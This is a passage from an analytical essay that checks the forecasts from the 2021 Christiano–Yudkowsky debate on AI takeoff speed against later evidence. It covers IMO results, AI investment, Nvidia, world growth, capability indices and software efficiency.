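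The systems scored 28 points, one short of gold. Christiano's terms gave no partial credit, so scores could only be multiples of seven, and reaching the threshold of 29 required five complete solutions. The systems had also taken up to three days on some problems. Christiano had said in advance that a silver or bronze, which he loosely put at 20%, wouldn't surprise him or earn Yudkowsky any credit.

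A year later, models from two companies reached the gold-medal standard. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the researcher Alexander Wei, who said that an experimental language model had worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind announced its result two days later in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Both models read the problems in ordinary language and solved the first five of the six.

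| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Score needed for gold | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Problems solved | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | 4.5 hours a day | 4.5 hours a day |
| Input | Formal translations made by people | Original wording | Original wording |
| Graders | Two mathematicians with IMO experience | Three former IMO medallists | IMO coordinators |

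### Judging the forecast

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained on Manifold how he would decide whether an AI qualified. Its developers had to build it and choose its settings before 15 July. It could draft many proofs of a problem but submit only one, and a company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

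He also addressed an ambiguity in the original exchange. Yudkowsky had referred to a capability existing by the end of 2025, which might allow an AI built in the autumn to attempt the July problems. Christiano would have given that version a probability of about 10%. The difference did not matter, because both companies ran their models within the contest's time limits and announced the results within a week.

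Outsiders could not check all the conditions under which the models produced their answers. The IMO confirmed that Google DeepMind's answers were correct, but its review did not cover the system that produced them. OpenAI published its proofs and said little about its methods. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned that a team of students might go from missing bronze to reliably winning gold if its leader could give them extra days, rewrite the questions or submit only the best of six attempts. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the developers had not disclosed beforehand. The uncertainty about conditions is a good reason not to compare the models closely with each other or with the human contestants, but it matters less for the forecast, because Christiano's terms already let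 an AI write many drafts and choose among them.

The Manifold market was to resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its price had reached 85% earlier in the year but had fallen to 45% by a few days before the contest. A reader later commented on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that the market had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". Yudkowsky had won his bit under the agreed scoring.

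### Did an AI solve the hardest problem?

For his 4% forecast, Christiano had to define the hardest problem before anybody had seen the exam. He chose problem 6, the last of the second day, unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases he chose problem 3, the last of the first day. Combinatorics problems, which involve counting and arranging things, often need an idea specific to the problem. Christiano expected these to be especially hard for machines, but thought machines might solve some algebra problems and most geometry problems mechanically.

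The exception applied in 2024. Problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra (Epoch AI, 2025), so problem 3 was the one that counted under the rule, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. AlphaProof did solve problem 6, which only five of the 609 human contestants solved. If Christiano had simply named problem 6, he would have had to rely on the time limit to say that the event hadn't happened.

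AlphaProof's solution also suggests that the exception was sensible. A human would solve that problem by proving a series of general facts about a function. AlphaProof kept applying the property given in the problem until it had a long case-by-case proof. Epoch AI doubted that this was a sign of any particularly important ability.

In 2025, problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so the rule chose problem 6. Neither gold-winning model solved it. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) cites difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. He rated problem 6 at 50, a level he had given to only two other IMO problems since 2000, and rated the other five problems at 25 or lower. No AI had solved the chosen problem in 2022 or 2023 either, so the event given a 4% chance did not happen.

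Readers had argued about the two probabilities in 2022. One thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest" problem than to win gold, because the people who set the exam don't consider whether a problem is hard for machines. The hardest problem might turn out to be an inequality that a standard program could prove in one line. Christiano admitted that the chance of this alone might be more than 4%. Another reader, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, thought gold was much easier. This reader went through the 2015 exam and found that a purpose-built program might score 35 points without getting close to solving the combinatorics in problem 6. The 2025 result followed that pattern almost exactly, except that general language models achieved it.

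Christiano gained nothing from being right about the hardest problem, because Yudkowsky had never given a probability for it. If Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained only log₂(0.96/0.92), or 0.06 bit.

### What Christiano said a gold would change

Christiano also said in his 2022 post that a gold might lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds, from 1 to 3 to 2 to 3, which implies that a gold is twice as likely if transformative AI is coming by 2040 as it would be otherwise. The second implies that a gold is about 2.3 times as likely if there will be a hard takeoff as it would be otherwise.

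If he was going to raise his estimates after a gold, he should also have lowered them as the contests passed without one, but only slightly, because he had given a gold just an 8% chance. Four contests without a gold should have lowered his 25% estimate to about 23.7% and his 30% estimate to about 28.3%.

The larger changes apply only in part, because Christiano had written that he would move in the same direction but by less if AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problems. AI won gold in one year out of four and missed the hardest problem. His rule therefore puts his new probability of a hard takeoff between 30% and 50%, but doesn't give an exact figure.

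He connected a gold with hard takeoff because it would suggest that "sociological facts and engineering effort" limit AI more than the slow growth of models does. If an ability is poor mainly because few people work on it, it can improve very quickly once a capable team tries. He had conceded something similar in 2021 about people who hold AI back from research and then suddenly stop.

Even so, Christiano said the result would provide little evidence about the main dispute. AI had almost no record on problems like these, so there was no trend to extend. Few people had invested in theorem proving, and it wasn't worth much money, so the result couldn't test his claims that crowded fields improve smoothly and that valuable ones attract investment early. He and Yudkowsky were also both optimistic about similar methods. He said the forecast mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never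 worked in.

By 2025 the amount of effort was harder to judge. *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes three people working for two months. This seems similar to the small team in Yudkowsky's examples, but they were building on language models that had already received enormous investment. OpenAI also said its new methods were general and not designed for the IMO. Google DeepMind also used a general model, though it added a collection of good solutions and some hints about IMO problems.

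The result is clearer by Christiano's own test, which is whether a little-known technology suddenly overtakes the best existing one. Three companies solved the same five problems in 2025. The third, a smaller firm called Harmonic, used formal proofs, as AlphaProof had. No company was far ahead. Epoch AI argued that the contest didn't even show that language models had caught up with AlphaProof, because none of the five problems was as hard as the hardest one AlphaProof had solved the year before. This looks more like the industry Christiano described than like a lone invention. But neither man had forecast it, so they get no credit for it under the 2022 terms.

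### Was the gold medal on trend?

Epoch AI thought the gold was only incremental progress. In May 2025, Google had announced that an earlier version of the same model had solved a problem from a comparable American contest. Chen rated that problem at 30, harder than anything either company's model solved in July. Publicly available models could already make good progress on some of the IMO problems. Epoch AI did consider the models' reliability new, since each submitted one proof per problem and made no logical errors in five of them.

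An unusually easy problem 3 also helped the models. Over 15% of contestants solved it, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years. In its preview, Epoch AI had given only a 5% chance that a language model would either show real creativity or solve problem 3 or 6. A language model did solve problem 3, but the problem was so easy that this was much less impressive than Epoch AI had envisaged. TheBayesian (2025), in *TheBayesian's Shortform*, likewise thought that Google DeepMind's gold was unsurprising and that its 2024 systems might well have won gold on this exam, but was surprised that OpenAI had won gold with a general language model.

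Others found a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. IMO contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a mathematician who thought AI was solving problems of about that length on the schedule shown in a chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Wei described a similar progression through four sets of mathematics problems, which take the best humans about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes per problem.

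One calculation posted after the results started from OpenAI's model o3, which could complete 20-minute software tasks 80% of the time. It assumed nine months of progress, with the task length doubling every three months. Three doublings give 160 minutes, well over 90. A critic used the same method but started from Google's model, which had scored about half marks on the American contest in May. The critic estimated that it would need two more doublings, or six months, to reach 80%, but the July contest was only two months away. The method could have predicted either success or failure in July, depending on assumptions that nobody had fixed in advance.

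Few forecasters had relied on such a trend with much confidence. In July 2021, the median public forecast for the first AI gold was 2043. A year later it was 2029, and in July 2024 it was still 2026. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's model, said the result had surprised many researchers at the company.

Christiano thought that initially overestimating the difficulty had lowered his final probability somewhat, but he didn't consider it the main reason the probability was low. In the comment he wrote before the 2025 contest, he said that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Progress that fast should happen about one time in ten, which is close to the 8% he gave to a gold. He had underestimated how fast progress would be, but fast progress can still be continuous.

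## Did investment and growth go the way either man expected?

AI investment has grown very fast since 2021, as Christiano expected. World output has kept growing at its usual rate, as Yudkowsky expected until the end. The steady growth in output is little evidence of who was right, because Christiano didn't expect it to speed up this soon either. In several other statements, they named amounts of money, which makes those statements easier to check.

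### What the large companies spend

Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research. By the time AI was transforming AI research, he expected "something more like trillions". Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model (Yudkowsky and Christiano). He thought investment would rise rapidly mainly if AI, like Bitcoin, could earn huge profits without regulators getting in the way.

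In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected capital spending of $720–740 billion for the year (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald's figures imply that they spent about $250 billion in 2024, so the total expected for 2026 is nearly three times as large.

Google's share of this is $195–205 billion. In 2021, Christiano said that by things getting "crazy" he meant Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Google's spending is now on a similar scale, but its data centres also run its search engine, video site and customers' software.

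The four companies' annual capital spending has not reached the trillions. If it kept growing by 70% a year, its average rate since 2024, it would pass $1 trillion in 2027 and $2 trillion in 2028. Their cumulative capital spending recently passed $2 trillion. At 70% annual growth, the cumulative total would reach $10 trillion, Christiano's estimate for the entire project of building transformative AI, in 2030. At 30%, it would do so in 2031. These comparisons are rough because the totals include Amazon's warehouses and leave out every other company.

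The build-up has also been too gradual for the exception Christiano allowed for, in which the world spends ten times as much on AI research in one year as in all previous years combined. The four companies' capital spending in 2026 is about half of what they had spent in all previous years.

Christiano was also right that the money would come "largely in hopes of future profit". The five largest technology companies now spend more on AI than their operations bring in, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From Operations* (Ehsan, 2026). They are making up the difference by borrowing and selling shares. So investment took off without the huge profits that Yudkowsky thought it would need.

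### What a single project costs

Yudkowsky said $50 billion would be weak evidence for Christiano's view and $10 trillion would be strong evidence. Both thresholds were for single projects, so company totals can't show whether either was met. In the log of 20–21 September 2021 with Christiano and colleagues, he applied them to "particular AGI megaprojects". In a later log with Christiano and Cotra, he described the $50 billion as money "invested in a model".

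The two wordings give different answers, because companies use one data centre for many models.

| Project | Date of figure | Cost | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI | 2023 | Over $100 million | Training one model |
| Hyperion, Meta | October 2025 | $27 billion | Buildings and power for one site in Louisiana, without the chips |
| Anthropic's US data centres | November 2025 | $50 billion | Sites in Texas and New York |
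| Stargate, OpenAI and partners | January 2025 | $500 billion over four years | Many sites |

The last three figures are plans. Stargate's planned spending is ten times the lower threshold of $50 billion, if a building programme counts as a project. If only the cost of one model counts, the known figures are far below that threshold. GPT-4 cost about one five-hundredth of it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion in total on computing power in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of any model.

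Christiano deserves a little credit here, but Yudkowsky never offered much. He said he was "not shocked" by the idea of AGI as a gigantic megaproject, and that he might have to be stingy with credit at $50 billion because a large corporation could simply decide to spend that much, years before the end. He also said he would start to be surprised if AGI attracted more investment than one factory belonging to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. Such a factory costs roughly $20 billion, so the large data-centre projects have also exceeded that.

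Nobody is close to the $10 trillion threshold. OpenAI may have made the largest commitment of any single AI developer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that it had agreed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, which is about a seventh of the threshold and covers far more than one model.

Yudkowsky's other sign that Christiano's view was right, ordinary good programmers earning $20 million a year, hasn't appeared either. Meta offered a handful of AI researchers packages worth over $100 million in 2025, but these researchers were among the most sought-after in the field.

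### Coding tools

Christiano expected Codex's value to climb quickly to a starting point of "<$10M/year" and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two years and programmers adopted it everywhere.

OpenAI withdrew the first Codex models in 2023 and later reused the name for a different tool, so nobody can follow the original product for long. The fairest substitute is the income of AI coding products in general. GitHub Copilot, which ran on Codex at first, went on sale in June 2022 for $10 a month. By October 2023, Microsoft was reporting more than a million paying users, or about $120 million a year at that price. The newer companies report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. By that measure, the coding program Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code each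 passed $1 billion in November 2025.

| Date | Christiano's curve, starting at $10 million in June 2022 | Income of leading products |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $25 million | About $120 million (Copilot) |
| November 2025 | $107 million | Over $2 billion (Cursor and Claude Code) |

By late 2025, two products were earning about 19 times the amount on his curve. Between the two dates in the table, income doubled about every six months instead of every twelve. Since the later figure excludes Copilot, the industry as a whole grew even faster.

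It is harder to say whether the growth was smooth. Cursor's run rate rose from about $100 million in January 2025 to $500 million in June and $1 billion in November. Claude Code went on general sale in May 2025, and its run rate passed $500 million by September and reached $2.5 billion by February 2026. Both would have been wins for Yudkowsky under a rule that counted any quadrupling within a year as a jump. But new products often grow like this while taking customers from older ones, and the industry already had more than a million paying users before either product began growing quickly.

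Christiano also expected the value of Codex to be modest compared with the cost of research, and this held up better. OpenAI and Anthropic were both still losing money in 2025. Christiano had argued that if a world-ending AI could appear suddenly, products earning $100 billion a year should appear suddenly too. The closest example so far is Claude Code in its first few months, with annual revenue one two-hundredth as large.

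On balance, Christiano was right about the direction of investment and growth but badly wrong about the speed. Yudkowsky made no forecast that the result could contradict, so he doesn't earn much credit from Christiano's error.

### Share prices and Nvidia

In September 2021, Christiano said that Yudkowsky should be surprised that AI companies "just keep going up". He asked whether Yudkowsky's view implied that they would never be worth tens of trillions of dollars before the end. At the end of October 2025, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta were together worth about $16 trillion, roughly twice their value at the time of the conversation. Much of that value comes from advertising, shopping and office software, so it isn't a clean measure of AI.

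The rise has not been steady. In late October 2026, a record fall in Alphabet's shares cut its market value by almost $500 billion, the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported in *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). That is nearly Nvidia's entire market value in September 2021. Alphabet's advertising income had grown at its slowest rate in five quarters, and investors were becoming more critical of the cost of data centres.

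Christiano's most specific market forecast was about Nvidia. He believed the company was selling its chips at a tenfold markup because it was so far ahead of its rivals, and that "nvidia can't maintain that markup". He thought the lead had survived because Nvidia hadn't sold many chips for AI, so there was little money to attract competitors. He had already lost one version of this bet over the previous year, when the semiconductor companies he had bought instead of Nvidia rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%. He said this only made him like the bet more, and he agreed to use TSMC as the comparison.

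Over the next twelve months he would have won narrowly, as Nvidia's shares fell by about 40% and TSMC's by about a third. Then ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By the end of October 2025, Nvidia had become the first company worth $5 trillion. Its shares were worth about nine times as much as in September 2021, and TSMC's about two and a half times as much.

The markup grew as well. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, rose from 65% in the financial year ending in January 2022 to 75% three years later. Nvidia therefore went from charging 2.9 times what its products cost to make to charging four times. These figures cover all of Nvidia's products, so they can't confirm the original tenfold estimate.

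The miss matters because Christiano's wider argument relies on competition. He expected large profits to attract rivals who would close any gap. When Christiano described Nvidia's lead, Yudkowsky said it sounded like "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs". Rivals did emerge, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's own AI chips. But Nvidia stayed far ahead for four years while its sales of data-centre chips grew to more than $100 billion a year. A company can evidently keep a valuable lead in a crowded industry for longer than Christiano thought. Nvidia's chips improved in fairly regular steps, though, so its lead isn't an example of a sudden jump in technology.

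### World growth

Yudkowsky wrote that he expected world output "to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly". So far it has stayed on trend. The International Monetary Fund's October 2025 *World Economic Outlook* put growth at 3.3% in 2024 and 3.2% in 2025, and forecast 3.1% for 2026. The exception was 2021, the year of the conversations, when output grew about 6% as the world recovered from the pandemic. Yudkowsky had said that growth from that recovery shouldn't count.

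At 3.3% a year, output grows by 14% in four years. Christiano's test requires 100%, so the world is nowhere near a four-year doubling.

Building data centres adds less to American output than the total spent on them, because the United States imports so much of the equipment. If an American company buys $1 billion of servers made in Taiwan, investment goes up by $1 billion, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract when they calculate output. The two cancel out, and the gain appears in the output of Taiwan, whose economy grew by more than 7% in 2025.

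Imports don't affect the world total, but the increase in the four companies' spending is still small relative to world output. Their annual spending rose by about $480 billion between 2024 and 2026, which is 0.4% of the roughly $120 trillion total, or 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. It added even that much only if none of the money would otherwise have been spent on something else.

### Why so much spending adds so little growth

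A small industry can grow fast for years before it has much effect on total output. Suppose AI produces 0.5 units of output for every 100 units from the rest of the economy, and AI's output grows by 70% a year while the rest of the economy stays the same size.

| Years from the start | AI output | Growth that AI adds over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 4.2 | 2.8% |
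| 6 | 12.1 | 7.5% |
| 7 | 20.5 | 11.9% |

For the first few years, AI's contribution would be hard to tell apart from an ordinary good year. By the seventh year, it would be larger than anything in modern records. The world of 2026 could be near the top of this table on either man's view, but on Yudkowsky's the world would end before reaching the lower rows.

Christiano's probabilities are consistent with this. He offered to bet on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, but gave it only about a 25% chance. If he had spread that evenly over the period, he would have given about a 5% chance to such growth beginning by 2026. The absence of such growth would then favour Yudkowsky only very slightly, by 1 to 0.95. Christiano would probably have put most of the 25% in later years, which makes the evidence weaker still.

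Both men also described how powerful AI could add little growth. Yudkowsky, who blamed regulation, could imagine a few months or years with "strange half-genius systems running around", but said that "they will still not be allowed to build houses". Christiano described an extreme case, which he called unlikely but coherent, in which AI takes over its own research before it has had any physical effect on the economy. He also said in a comment on the logs that if takeoff did turn out to be fast, AI companies would most likely be only about 1% of the economy when it began.

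Cotra has since come to worry about something similar. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, discuss how much warning people will get. Cotra fears that AI's effects will be "really back-loaded" because companies will apply it almost entirely to further AI research. They would release just enough products to keep investors interested, and would not bother perfecting a personal assistant that would be much easier to build later. Narayanan expects the effects to spread gradually over decades, whatever happens inside the laboratories, because he thinks AI has to learn many jobs inside real organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences.

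Cotra's scenario combines the heavy investment Christiano predicted with the late, sudden change Yudkowsky predicted. Narayanan's scenario has heavy investment and slow adoption but no explosion. Ordinary growth in 2026 fits both, so it can't show whether people will get the years of warning that made the original question important.

### Which growth figure would separate them?

The best candidate for a test is world growth of 10% in a single year, clearly caused by AI, since both men agreed that this would look like Christiano's forecast. A lower figure would be less useful. When Christiano suggested 7%, Yudkowsky worried that growth might reach that level without much help from AI, since the growth rate has never been constant over the long run.

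The 7% figure came up in the two men's forecasts of whether a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis before world economic growth reached that rate. Mathematicians obtained a proof with AI in November 2026, when the world economy was still growing at about 3%. Given the probabilities the two men stated, this result favours Yudkowsky by at most 2 to 1.

It also resembles a sign Christiano himself had named. Asked what would make him think he was living in Yudkowsky's world, he mentioned AI that "looks really smart but it's just not adding much value". He admitted this would be hard to measure. The growth figures support this sign, though the income from coding tools is evidence against it. The sign would become stronger with each further year in which AI can do much more skilled work while growth stays near 3%.

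*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a newer bet, on growth in the United States, that the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others agreed in August. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, rises by at least 15% within a year at any point before the end of 2033. His side staked $60,000 against $240,000, which implies a 20% chance of winning. The terms compare each quarter with the highest level reached up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. At a normal growth rate of 2%, a 15% rise would take about seven years.

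This would be good evidence about whether explosive growth is coming, but it wouldn't settle the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Four straight years of 15% growth would raise output per person by 75%, which is less than a doubling. A single year at 15% could also be the start of either man's takeoff, depending on whether growth over the next few years was 20% or far faster. And if the world ended as abruptly as Yudkowsky expected, the growth figures published before then would all look normal.

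## Have AI capabilities advanced smoothly or in jumps?

Growth figures may not show the effects of AI until very late, so a jump should be easier to find in AI capabilities. In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that anybody could say what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress should measure. There has since been a serious attempt to define that axis, and enough time has passed to check several technical statements that he and Christiano made.

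### An axis for the graph

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models all score close to zero on it and later ones all score close to 100%. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gets around this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. The model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))), which is 50% when capability equals difficulty.

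According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers estimate all three quantities from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. They set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. On any one benchmark, a gain of a given number of points always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Going from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

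*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied an early version of the method to 179 models. The best scores had risen in roughly a straight line, although the method did not require this. The ten best models were also within about four months of progress of each other, as Christiano would expect of an industry.

### A steeper line since 2024

The straight line became steeper in the autumn of 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering. Its makers train it partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score has risen 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

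It's possible to measure the change in the way AI Impacts measured jumps in older technologies, as years of progress at the earlier rate.

| Model and trend line | Points above the line | Years ahead at that line's rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024), against the line for earlier models | 4 | 0.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026), against the line for reasoning models | 6 | 0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, against the line for earlier models extended to 2026 | 28 | 4.3 |

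The arrival of reasoning models was a jump of about eight months, too small to appear in AI Impacts' survey, which ignored anything under ten years. Most of the larger 4.3-year lead in the last row built up over two years of faster progress. An acceleration will eventually produce a large figure on this measure even if no single model makes a large jump.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. On three measures, the best predictor of later results was a pair of straight lines separated by a one-off jump, with the second line two to three times as steep as the first. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. This leaves the argument unsettled, because a new idea that abruptly changes the slope is closer to Yudkowsky's view and a smooth acceleration is closer to Christiano's. An earlier Epoch AI analysis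 dated the change in the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, so the cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself.

Progress on the fourth measure, which used only WeirdML, didn't speed up. WeirdML gives models five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained for such conditions. The three measures on which progress sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. AI progress may have sped up much less in other areas.

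### The record scores of November 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Extending the trend for reasoning models gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the expected range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the score notable but "just one data point". A change in the scoring method that month moved scores by only about one point on average, which is too little to explain the gap.

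A five-month lead is far too small to call a discontinuity. It might be the start of an acceleration, and later models will make that clearer. The record in May 2027 should be about 181 if Fable 5.2 was just early and progress continues at 14 points a year, or about 188 if progress has doubled in speed.

About a week after Fable 5.2 set the record, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Yudkowsky asked in 2021 why the leading AI project should have a close rival, and so far the leader has usually had one.

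### What a smooth index can hide

Yudkowsky's point about world output applies equally to an index of 41 benchmarks, because a leap on one benchmark barely changes the total. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a more basic objection, that the size of a point on the index depends on the statistical model, as it does with IQ. A rise in IQ from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. Researchers also design new benchmarks around what current models can and can't do. The 2024 acceleration could therefore be partly an artefact, even though it appears on more than one measure.

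The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analyses. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved the 16.1%, while Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released twelve days earlier, scored 8.3%.

The doubling of the success rate in twelve days is consistent with a smooth curve. Fable 5 was nearly five points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the capabilities index. With a slope of 0.16, between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, five points are enough to double a success rate that starts this low. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano too readily inferred smooth effects from smooth technology, and the doubling is a small example of how the two can differ.

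Performance on real work is also still low. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard the organisation sets for its employees.

### How quickly did software improve?

Christiano started from OpenAI's measurements of efficiency in image recognition. He expected the computing power an AI would need to foom to fall "significantly slower than 2x/year", and thought the computing power needed for other tasks would also tend to fall more slowly than 2x/year.

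Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. Over four years, that rate cuts the requirement to about one thirteen-hundredth, compared with a sixteenth if it falls twofold a year. Anson Ho and other researchers published an earlier estimate in 2024 that the requirement for language models halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. Both rates are faster than Christiano's estimate.

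The exact number is doubtful because two effects exaggerate the gain. Developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes the small models look efficient if the computing power used for the large ones isn't counted. Reasoning models also use more computing power each time they answer a question, which a measure of training doesn't include. Still, these effects would have to be very large to reduce the gain from sixfold to below twofold.

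A less noticed exchange in Christiano and colleagues went better for Yudkowsky. He guessed that doubling the world's computing hardware might bring AGI forward by only about three months. Christiano asked whether he thought three months of software progress was usually worth a doubling of spending on computing power, and put his own figure at about a year. At sixfold a year, software progress is worth a doubling every 4.6 months, which is closer to Yudkowsky's figure than to Christiano's. Yudkowsky had also expected software to matter more and more as AGI approached, and thought this would be visible in advance.

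Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, now describes the field similarly in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributing most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than five times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, which finished training in 2022.

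But software progress can speed up without becoming jumpier. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it for their experiments. Christiano's deeper claim was that valuable progress takes a lot of work, and the leading companies have put enormous work into these gains, though he was wrong about how much progress that work would produce.

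### Was reasoning training more than stacking layers?

Yudkowsky expected GPT-3's successors to need a big architectural innovation, "not Stack More Layers", before they really understood what was going on. Christiano thought that more layers would be enough, perhaps with a change to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. GPT-3's loss measured how badly it predicted the next word, and he considered that signal too noisy.

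Reasoning training fits his description rather well. The network is still a transformer, and the main change is that developers now reward it for reaching the right answer as well as training it to predict text.

Reasoning models also resemble an innovation that Yudkowsky said sounded large, though he wasn't sure he was imagining it correctly. Christiano had included it in a list of possible innovations for him to rate, calling it "internal stochastic actions trained with reinforce", where REINFORCE is a standard method of reinforcement learning. A reasoning model picks its intermediate steps partly at random and learns from the result, which is at least closely related. But Christiano may have meant something deeper inside the network, so the match is weak evidence.

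Yudkowsky was more definite about context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. He said tripling it would be "no biggie", but a change that lengthened it a hundredfold would be big. GPT-3 could handle about 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words, and several companies now sell models that handle a million. By that test the field has had at least one large change, although it came through many separate improvements.

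By the end of the list, Christiano had decided that counting big changes was the wrong approach. He proposed asking instead whether new models followed the old relationship between size and performance, with each change worth at most a 10- or 100-fold increase in computing power, or did radically better. He had also told Cotra that any big break in that relationship would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

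*Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, has a table of relevant figures from Kaplan's article. The table lists each model's loss after its first stage of training, on ordinary text, and its score on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Loss on text | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

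GPT-4.5, an example of stacking more layers, predicts text much better than GPT-4o and scores ten points higher. The reasoning model o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though it predicts text hardly any better. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also predict text about equally well but score 130, 133 and 140.

OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power went into these models. If GPT-4.5 took ten times as much as GPT-4o, ten points would correspond to a tenfold increase in computing power, and o3's 22 points would correspond to an increase of about 160 times, slightly above the upper end of Christiano's range. The figure would be lower if the extra computing o3 does while answering were also counted.

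So Christiano was closer to right about what kind of change would be needed, but reasoning training was a bigger break from the size trend than he seems to have expected. He had said he expected GPT-3's successors to "gracefully glide up" to human level. Reasoning training didn't remain one company's secret. In January 2025, four months after o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that scored four points higher than o1-preview on the index. By August 2025, GPT-5 was almost exactly on the new trend line.

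### From school mathematics to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the best test of Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would pass through the range of human ability faster and faster, because AI results in the subject run from school exercises to open problems.

| Date | AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | About 7% on the MATH benchmark | A computer science PhD student who didn't much like mathematics scored about 40% |
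| June 2022 | About 50% on MATH, by Google's Minerva | Above that student |
| July 2025 | Gold-medal standard at the IMO | Roughly the top 8% of contestants |
| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Mathematicians had tried since 1859 |

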